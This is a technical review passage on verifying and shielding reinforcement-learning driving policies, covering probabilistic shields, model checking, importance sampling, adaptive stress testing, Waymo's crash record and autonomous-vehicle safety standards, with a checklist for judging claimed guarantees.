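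*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) compares a safety filter that adapts to the policy's confidence with fixed filters of different strictness. In preliminary experiments on the F1TENTH platform for small race cars, the adaptive filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter under the conditions it was designed for. Outside those conditions, it was as safe as the most conservative fixed filter.

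Li and colleagues varied how risk-averse the learner was. When it considered only the worst 10% of returns, it treated normal situations as dangerous and tended to freeze. Violations increased when it considered all returns. Considering the worst 25% was the best compromise. RUDC took an average of 22 milliseconds per decision and always less than 60, well within the 100 available.

#### Whether the guarantee survives

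Li and colleagues describe their filter as maintaining safety guarantees, but they don't prove this for the loosened condition. The usual proof no longer works because, when h is 0, the loosened condition lets it fall to −δ, while the ordinary one requires it to stay at 0 or above. If this continues, h can approach −δ/η.

A weaker guarantee remains if δ never exceeds some maximum δ_max. If h is at least −δ_max/η at one step, the condition gives

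$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge -(1-\eta)\,\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\eta} - \delta_{\max} = -\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\eta}$$

so h stays above that level. For example, let the required distance between the centres of two cars be 5 metres, with η = 0.1 and δ_max = 0.5 m². The squared distance can then fall from 25 to 20 m², which is a distance of 4.47 metres. If the cars touch at 4.5 metres, the guarantee no longer rules out a collision. Requiring 5.1 metres instead would keep them at least 4.58 metres apart. A designer can therefore loosen the filter and still have a proof, but the larger required distance takes back some of the freedom gained.

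That proof also requires accurate predictions of the other vehicles' movements and a control that satisfies the condition within the car's physical limits, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. The strict filter's 4.6% violation rate suggests these assumptions already failed in the simulator, since the filter should otherwise have prevented every collision it was designed to cover.

The policy's confidence can't replace the missing proof, because all five networks were trained in the same simulator and can agree on a wrong answer. For a probabilistic guarantee, the designer would have to show that the policy is rarely wrong when it is confident.

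### How much different shields block

Heck and colleagues measured permissiveness directly, as the share of an agent's choices that a shield allows during the first 50 steps. Their tests used small grid worlds and a power-management problem. In one of them, a delivery drone has to avoid obstacles and other drones. A greedy agent, trained without regard to safety, fails there with probability 0.240. Each entry for a risk limit gives the share of its choices allowed, followed by its risk with the shield:

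| Shield | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 | Checks per second | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 21%, 0.000 | 21%, 0.000 | 2,700 | 2 |
| Pessimistic | 21%, 0.000 | 21%, 0.000 | 2,300 | 2 |
| Fixed limit on added risk per action | 21%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.240 | 2,600 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 81%, 0.234 | 100%, 0.242 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Built from a log | 26%, 0.050 | 66%, 0.200 | 1,600 | 229 |
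| Built while running | 25%, 0.049 | 54%, 0.160 | 700 | 432 |
| Built from a log, no memory of the run | 21%, 0.000 | 24%, 0.054 | 1,200 | 194 |

The optimistic shield allowed most choices but exceeded the limit of 0.05 almost fivefold. The shield with a fixed limit per action jumped from blocking nearly every risky choice to blocking none, as in the two-gap example. The shields built from the agent's own choices used the permitted risk much better, and they respect the limit by design.

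Even the best of these safe shields blocked 74% of the greedy agent's choices at a limit of 0.05 and 78% at 0.01. At 0.0001, the shield might therefore allow little more than the safest actions, though Heck and colleagues did not test limits that low. Their test problems also allow behaviour that carries no risk, which may not be possible at an intersection.

The share of choices a shield allows also depends on the agent. The shield built from a log allowed 83% of a timid agent's choices at a limit of 0.01, more than it allowed the greedy agent at 0.2. Training a policy to be careful can therefore reduce interventions more than raising the limit twentyfold. For an agent that acts at random, the shield without memory allowed more choices (81% against 72% at a limit of 0.2), probably because such an agent rarely repeats the same history.

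The shields need little computing time in these tests. Even 700 checks per second is far more than a car needs if it makes ten decisions per second. Runs of 200 steps reduced the slowest shield to about 300 checks per second. In most tests, the shield built from a log was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps, although the greedy drone needed more. The driving model with one car and one pedestrian has about 260 times as many states as the largest test problem, which has 87,000.

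These shares don't translate directly into speed. In the two-gap example, the shield blocks only one of the four combinations of gap and action, but that restriction causes the entire delay.

### Setting the operating point

The designer should choose the required safety level before looking at speeds, then test risk thresholds around it. Limits of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 are a reasonable start, with more values added where the results change sharply. Each threshold needs its own training runs, because a policy trained under one shield may rely on actions that another shield blocks. One run per threshold is not enough, because results can vary widely. In Li and colleagues' tests with random destinations, the success rate of ordinary learning had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

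The main plot shows the average time, with timeouts counted in full, against the collision risk. At strict thresholds, 10,000 simulated runs can't distinguish the points, because they contain one collision on average at a risk of 0.0001 and usually none at 0.00001. For these points, the designer can calculate the trained policy's risk in the model. Plots of the frozen rate, interventions and harsh braking against the threshold show how the car stays safe. If the frozen rate rises while the risk stays the same, the stricter threshold reduces progress without making the car safer.

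When the car freezes, the designer should find out why before relaxing the limit. One way is to collect states in which the shield stopped the car from going, and simulate the blocked action many times, followed by the safest available driving. About 30,000 runs without a collision show that the action's risk is below 0.0001. If the shield rated it as riskier than that, one of its assumptions is probably too pessimistic. Changing one assumption at a time can identify it:

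| Possible cause | Test in the simulator | Remedy within the same risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | Halve the grid step | Use a finer grid where the car freezes |
| Wide probability intervals | Use the simulator's true probabilities | Collect more data |
| Taking the lowest value over small scenes | Solve one crowded scene as a whole | Include more road users in each scene |
| Extreme assumptions about other drivers | Relax one assumed limit at a time | Set limits from recorded traffic |
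| Poorly trained policy | Put another policy behind the same shield | Retrain, starting from a policy that can cross |

Several of these causes have appeared in experiments. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that used the true probabilities let the learner explore more freely than one that used estimated intervals. In their paper on scene decomposition, Bouton and colleagues suggest using larger scenes to reduce excessive caution in crowds. They also applied the shield to a hand-written driving policy, which was slow in heavy traffic with or without the shield, so relaxing the threshold would not have made it faster.

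If the simulations confirm that the blocked actions are as risky as the shield calculated, the limit itself is slowing the car. Relaxing it would then mean accepting more collisions, so whoever set the safety requirement should make that decision.

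## Testing the finished policy and judging it for the road

After the designer tunes the threshold, the trained policy's actual risk is still unknown. A limit on each action doesn't bound the risk of a whole turn, so the finished policy must be checked separately. A tester can prove an upper bound on the risk, calculate the risk in a finite model, or estimate it from simulated runs. Each result applies to a mathematical or simulated intersection, so someone still has to decide what it means for a real one.

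Krasowski explains that complete checks are often infeasible for driving because the tester would have to work out every traffic situation that could occur, verify the policy in all of them, and start again after each update. Existing methods therefore check only a few steps ahead, use small models or reach a weaker conclusion.

### Bounding the risk of a neural network

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker calculate an upper bound on the probability that a trained network fails within a few steps. They assume the tester knows how the system moves and how often its actions go wrong. In their tests, the system carried out each action twice with probability 0.2.

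Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the method groups states into boxes. For example, one box might cover all states with the car 13 to 15 metres from a crosswalk and travelling at 8 to 10 m/s. The program computes limits on the network's output over the whole box. If these limits show that the network brakes everywhere in the box, the program moves the box forward by one step. If they don't settle which action the network takes, the program splits the box in two and computes new limits for each half.

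After half a second of braking at 4 m/s², the new box extends from 8.5 to 11.5 metres and from 6 to 8 m/s. It is wider than the old one and includes combinations that no car can reach. A car now travelling at 8 m/s started at 10 m/s and has covered 4.5 metres, so it can't be more than 10.5 metres from the crosswalk. The calculation still includes these impossible states, which can make the policy look more dangerous than it is.

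The boxes and the moves between them form a finite MDP. At each step, an imaginary opponent chooses which part of the box the car is in. Probabilistic model checking computes the highest probability of failure the opponent can cause, which is an upper bound for every state in the starting box. If the bound is too high, the program splits the starting box and repeats the calculation.

Bacci and Parker applied the method to networks that balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart. For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound was zero, which proves that a pendulum starting there cannot fail within seven steps. They got no further than seven steps on either task, whereas the shielded left turns of Bouton and colleagues took 17 to 28 steps on average.

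Their later paper, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers policies that choose actions at random and includes a car-following task. The car in front drives at a constant 28 m/s. The ego vehicle starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 m/s and can speed up or slow down at only 1 m/s². The lowest upper bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 0.031. Other settings of the program gave bounds as high as 0.62 for the same task, so the bounds depend on how coarse the calculation is as well as how well the policy drives.

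A bigger problem is that the seven-step horizon can end before an unavoidable collision. If the ego vehicle starts 3 metres behind the other car at 32 m/s, which is 4 m/s faster than that car, it needs a gap of 8 metres to slow to the same speed, so it will crash whatever the policy does. The bound of 0.031 is still correct because the collision happens soon after the seven steps it covers.

### Calculating the risk in a finite model

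When the model is already finite, as in the table of Bouton and colleagues, the tester doesn't need boxes. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, begin at the initial state and ask the network how likely it is to choose each action. They add every state that could follow and repeat the process until no new states appear. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

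$$\sum_a T(s,a,s')\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a. If it accelerates with probability 0.3, and accelerating leads to s′ with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of a collision. Since the program only needs the network's outputs, it can check networks of any size.

The tester must check the exact version of the policy that will drive. In one test, Gross and Spieker checked a policy that controls a player climbing a wall while objects fall from above. The trained policy chose its actions at random, with learned probabilities. Its collision probability was 1, but it came out as 0 when Gross and Spieker assumed that the policy always took its most likely action.

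That test had 40,960 states and took 22 minutes. Bouton and colleagues' model with one car and one pedestrian has about 570 times as many states, so checking it would take about nine days if the time per state stayed the same. That is acceptable for a final check but too slow to repeat after every training run.

The method also requires a policy without memory, which rules out Bouton and colleagues' system for hidden road users because its networks are recurrent. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a faster check for recurrent policies. The check estimates the share of possible histories that lead to an unsafe action, with a stated error and confidence, and took milliseconds on simulated navigation tasks.

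#### Checking one decision at a time

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes tools that examine single decisions as the most mature. These tools check whether any input in a given set, such as all sensor readings within a certain error, could lead a network to choose an unsafe action.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They took a clear and a foggy image from the same spot and calculated how far the steering could change for any blend of the two. The largest network had 101,888 neurons, and checking 133 spots along a road took minutes on one graphics processor. One policy steered worst at an intermediate level of degradation, so it would have passed a test that used only clear and fully degraded images.

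Ghalan and colleagues judged each steering error by how far it would move the car sideways. Their limit corresponds to an error of 0.84 degrees, which takes the car out of its lane if it lasts about 1.85 seconds. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, and they excluded intersections from all measurements. At an intersection, checking each decision separately would also miss risks that build up over the turn, a limitation that Marzari and colleagues stress.

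### Model checking a left turn

UPPAAL is a model checker for systems in which timing matters. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) connects it to CommonRoad, a set of driving scenarios and tools, and automatically translates scenarios into UPPAAL models. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) applied an improved version to a car turning left at an intersection.

The program searches every sequence of actions in the model and keeps those that never cause a collision or take the car off the road. These sequences form a shield, which took 34.8 seconds to compute. Training with the shield took another 15 seconds and 20 episodes. With an ordinary reward function and no shield, training took 311 seconds and 500 episodes.

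The guarantee is absolute within the model, so it has no collision probability attached. But the other vehicles follow fixed paths and never react to the ego vehicle. Gu also notes that in earlier experiments with the tool, computing time grew exponentially with the length of the manoeuvre.

Simulations in UPPAAL can also reveal faulty assumptions before training. Gu deliberately made the car's measurements too coarse by rounding them to one decimal place and taking them less often. In some simulated runs, the shielded car then came closer to another vehicle than Gu's safety threshold of three times the collision distance. With finer measurements, this did not happen in any of 100 runs. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a risk of up to 3% per run, so the check is better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

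### Fifty runs for a continuous controller

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, treat the controller as a black box and allow any speed or turning rate within a range. Their method has three steps:

1. They take a controller that already behaves safely, add random disturbances to its commands and test it in simulation. They enlarge the disturbances for as long as every test run meets the requirement.
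2. A learner may then adjust the controller's commands within the range tested. Its reward depends only on progress towards the goal.
3. They test the trained policy in new runs.

The last step is necessary because a learner doesn't choose its adjustments at random, and here most of them were near the edge of the permitted range.

By the calculation behind the rule of three, 50 safe runs out of 50 give 92.3% confidence that the policy's safety probability is at least 0.95, because a policy with a safety probability of exactly 0.95 would complete all 50 safely only about 7.7% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). Reaching the same confidence for 0.9999 would take about 26,000 runs, all of them safe.

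The test task was far simpler than a left turn. A small robot had to reach a goal and turn away in a prescribed direction whenever an obstacle came too close. The learner could change the robot's speed by only 0.002 m/s and its turning rate by 0.01 rad/s. In 200 runs, the average score rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which could be due to chance.

This kind of test also becomes less reliable if a team retrains until a policy passes. A policy that is unsafe in 5% of runs has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 safe runs and passing. If the team tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 55%. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 7.7% over ten attempts, the test has to require 95 safe runs from each policy, and the team has to decide on the number of attempts beforehand.

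| Method | What it computes | Size handled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, pendulum | Upper bound on failure within 7 steps | About 225,000 boxes, 50 minutes | Zero for part of the starting region |
| *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, car following | Upper bound on a collision within 7 steps | 16,899 abstract states, 152 minutes | 0.031 |
| Gross and Spieker, avoiding two obstacles | Collision probability within 100 steps | 15,625 states, 22 minutes | 0.84 |
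| Gu, left turn | Actions that never lead to a collision | One scenario, 34.8 seconds | No collisions in the model |
| Krasowski and colleagues, small robot | Lower bound on the share of safe runs | 50 runs | 0.95 with 92.3% confidence |

The table's only numerical bound for traffic is 310 times the limit of 0.0001. Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main obstacle to checking whole runs, and note that the field has no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

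### Making rare collisions common

Simulation can handle policies and traffic models that are too large for a proof, but ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails in 3.6 of 10,000 runs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of about 10% requires observing 100 failures, which takes 280,000 runs on average. If the robot failed in 1 of 10,000 runs, it would take a million runs.

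Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for the change. If a situation x has probability p(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the modified simulator, each run counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated risk is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i$$

where f is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 is distracted. The ego vehicle collides in 10% of turns in front of a distracted driver and never in front of an attentive one, so its true collision risk is 0.0001 per turn. In 10,000 ordinary runs, a tester would see about ten distracted drivers and one collision.

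The tester now makes half of the drivers distracted. Each run with a distracted driver gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 drivers are distracted and about 100 runs end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is 100 × 0.002/2,000 = 0.0001 per run, with a standard error of about 10% of that value. Ordinary simulation would need about a million runs for the same precision.

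The method works this well only if the tester knows which events cause collisions. Suppose the policy also collides in 0.005% of turns in front of attentive drivers, for an unrelated reason. The true risk is then 0.00015. There is a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 runs with attentive drivers includes such a collision, in which case the estimate stays near 0.0001 with a misleadingly small standard error. If one such collision occurs, its weight is almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0011.

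Keeping some probability on every possible situation, as the robot paper does, makes the estimate correct on average but doesn't prevent these jumps. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the problem with an estimator whose guarantee holds for a limited number of runs. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the estimate and, separately, the confidence that the random sample supports it.

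Long runs cause further trouble if the tester changes the probabilities at every step, because the weights multiply. In a turn of 60 steps with weights of 0.5 or 1.5 per step, the total weight can be anywhere from about 10⁻¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁰. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate. It is usually safer to change the probabilities of only a few important events, such as whether the driver is distracted.

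### Searching for the worst disturbances

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that make the driving system crash. The learner controls disturbances in the simulator and earns more reward when likely disturbances cause a collision than when far-fetched ones do. If a run ends without a collision, the learner receives a penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles, so it can improve before it has caused any collisions.

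Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in this way. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway, and the learner added errors to the truck's measurement of its position. They also trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce dangerous errors. It generated a set of errors, trained on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and repeated the process.

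| Method | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random errors | 2,000 | 0.0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

Of the two targeted methods, adaptive stress testing found collisions very efficiently, but they were mostly variations of a single pattern. The diffusion model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved much more plausible errors. In five of its nine collisions, the truck could still have prevented the crash by braking within its limits, so these suggest faults in the planner.

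The methods chose the sensor errors in order to cause crashes, so the collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% are not estimates of the truck's risk. The 2,000 ordinary runs put that risk below 0.0015, but only for this scenario and the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues deliberately made these errors large. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the measured position along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. A real sensor that meets this specification should produce smaller errors.

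At a left turn, a similar search could control the oncoming driver's braking or when a pedestrian steps out. Developers can then fix the failures it finds and use importance sampling to estimate the remaining risk.

### A precise answer about the wrong traffic

More runs reduce random error but do not correct errors in the simulator. In the example with distracted drivers, 200,000 modified runs would give an estimate of 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 1%. But if one real driver in 200 is distracted, rather than the one in 1,000 assumed in the simulator, the true risk is 0.0005, five times the estimate.

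The tester can easily correct this mistake without a new simulation by keeping the recorded runs and changing the weight of each distracted driver from 0.002 to 0.01. Missing behaviour is harder to fix. If no simulated driver ever flashes the headlights to let the ego vehicle go first, reweighting the runs can't show how the policy would respond.

A policy can also respond wrongly to simulated images that look realistic. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to create foggy images with a standard formula. The results closely matched the fog in their simulator, with an R² of 0.848 for the road area (1 is a perfect match). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula. Formulas for creating night images failed in the same way.

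A developer should therefore compare the policy's decisions as well as the images or trajectories. The developer can replay recorded left turns in the simulator and check whether the policy chooses the same actions with simulated sensor data as with real data. The developer can also compare how often real and simulated drivers yield, brake late or block the exit. Agreement on these points makes a simulated risk estimate more believable, but rare behaviour remains uncertain because the recordings contain few examples of it.

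### Learning and safety checks in commercial vehicles

The truck software that Warner and colleagues tested shows how a company can combine optimisation with separate safety checks. Three of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer. The planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, and adjusts it for safety and comfort by mathematical optimisation. The safety checks can override the planner. Reinforcement learning is used only in the test program, which is designed to make the truck crash.

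The overrides work like a shield, and neither establishes a probability bound on its own. To establish one, the company would need a model of traffic, a proof that covers the planner and the overrides together, and evidence that the model fits the roads where the truck drives.

#### What Waymo's record can and can't test

Waymo has much more direct evidence of safety. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). No simulation can replace this evidence, because it comes from driving among real pedestrians and drivers, with real sensor errors.

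The record doesn't test a limit such as "at most one collision in 10,000 left turns", because it averages over all kinds of driving and counts only crashes with injuries. At four left turns every five miles, as assumed earlier, 270 million miles would contain 216 million turns, and a car that just met the limit would have 21,600 collisions during them. Someone could use the data to test the limit very accurately, but only by counting the turns and every collision during them, separately for each major software version.

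An average also doesn't show why the cars are safe, because it combines the effects of the sensors, the software, the choice of streets and the company's operations. The crash rate could be low even with a badly wrong traffic model if the cars keep large safety margins. If a formal guarantee failed at one type of intersection, the failure might not be visible in the total.

Fortune reported that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars driving on city streets.

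All those drives satisfied "never collide", so they count as successes under the most common formal requirement. To count them as failures, the designer would need a rule such as G ¬in_closed_area and a perception system that recognises a closure. The reports don't include the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them, but they show a situation that a safety argument for freeways has to cover.

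### What standards and laws ask for

Companies usually present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ghalan and colleagues describe the main standards behind such arguments:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning components |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions |
| ISO 8800 | Safety of AI components |
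| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product as a whole |

ISO 26262 covers the hazard if the ego vehicle's brakes fail during a left turn, while ISO 21448 covers it if all the vehicle's parts work but the policy misjudges a gap. Ghalan and colleagues point out that all four standards fit learned policies poorly, because the standards rely on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail.

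*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the safety-case approach to reinforcement learning. Its example is a small simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The plan includes 500 random test runs, another 250 that start close to an obstacle, and a model check of a simplified version of the task. This combination of methods would suit a left turn, but there are too few runs. Even 500 runs without a collision would only show that the risk per run is below 0.6%.

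Legal requirements for automated driving differ by jurisdiction. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires that automated lane-keeping systems cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't cover left turns in a city. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, the federal road safety agency ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and California uses permits to control where driverless cars may operate.

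The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. A car that makes 12 left turns an hour, each with a collision risk of 0.0001, would average 0.0012 collisions an hour. Even if the rest of its driving carried no risk of death, it could meet the criterion only if no more than one in 12,000 of these collisions was fatal. None of these laws sets a maximum collision probability for a single turn, so the developer has to derive one and defend it.

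Road driving alone can't supply all the evidence that a policy is safe. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement over a human rate of one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres. Waymo's 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) are enough to compare rates of injury crashes, which are much more common, but by that calculation they are too few to show a lower rate of fatal ones.

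#### Where a simulated guarantee fits

A guarantee from a model can support one part of the safety case. Suppose a proof limits the collision risk of a left turn to 0.0001 as long as the model's assumptions hold. Suppose also that recorded traffic shows other road users break these assumptions in at most 0.0002 of turns, and separate tests show the car overlooks a road user in at most 0.0003. Even if every such failure causes a collision, the total risk is at most 0.0006.

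In this example, a stricter proof would hardly help, because five sixths of the permitted risk comes from the traffic assumptions and the sensors. The developer can use the calculation to decide where to collect more data. If the two measured limits each have 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, and the safety case should also state this joint confidence.

Before any road test, the developer can also use the simulated guarantee to rule out a policy that is too dangerous even under favourable assumptions. The guarantee covers combinations of events that test drivers may never encounter. But it can't show that its assumptions hold, so the developer needs road data before removing the safety driver, and has to keep checking the assumptions afterwards.

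### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

The original left-turn experiment of Bouton and colleagues shows how to examine a claim of "99.99% safe":

| Item | What to find out | The left-turn experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Which events count as failures? | Any collision, or never reaching the goal |
| Period | Does the probability apply to a step, a turn or a mile? | The claim is for a turn, but the shield limits the risk of each action |
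| Model | Where do the traffic probabilities come from, and what do they leave out? | Hand-written behaviour on a 2-metre grid, with drivers who always yield to crossing pedestrians |
| Perception | Does the proof include missed and hidden road users? | No, the car knows where everyone is |
| Fallback | What happens when no action is allowed, and is that safe? | The car takes the safest action in the table, or brakes hard if both a car and a pedestrian are present |
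| Confidence | How sure is the result, given the amount of data? | 10,000 runs without a collision show a risk below 0.0003 with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Has anyone tested the assumptions outside the simulator? | No, the test traffic follows the same behavioural rules as the model |
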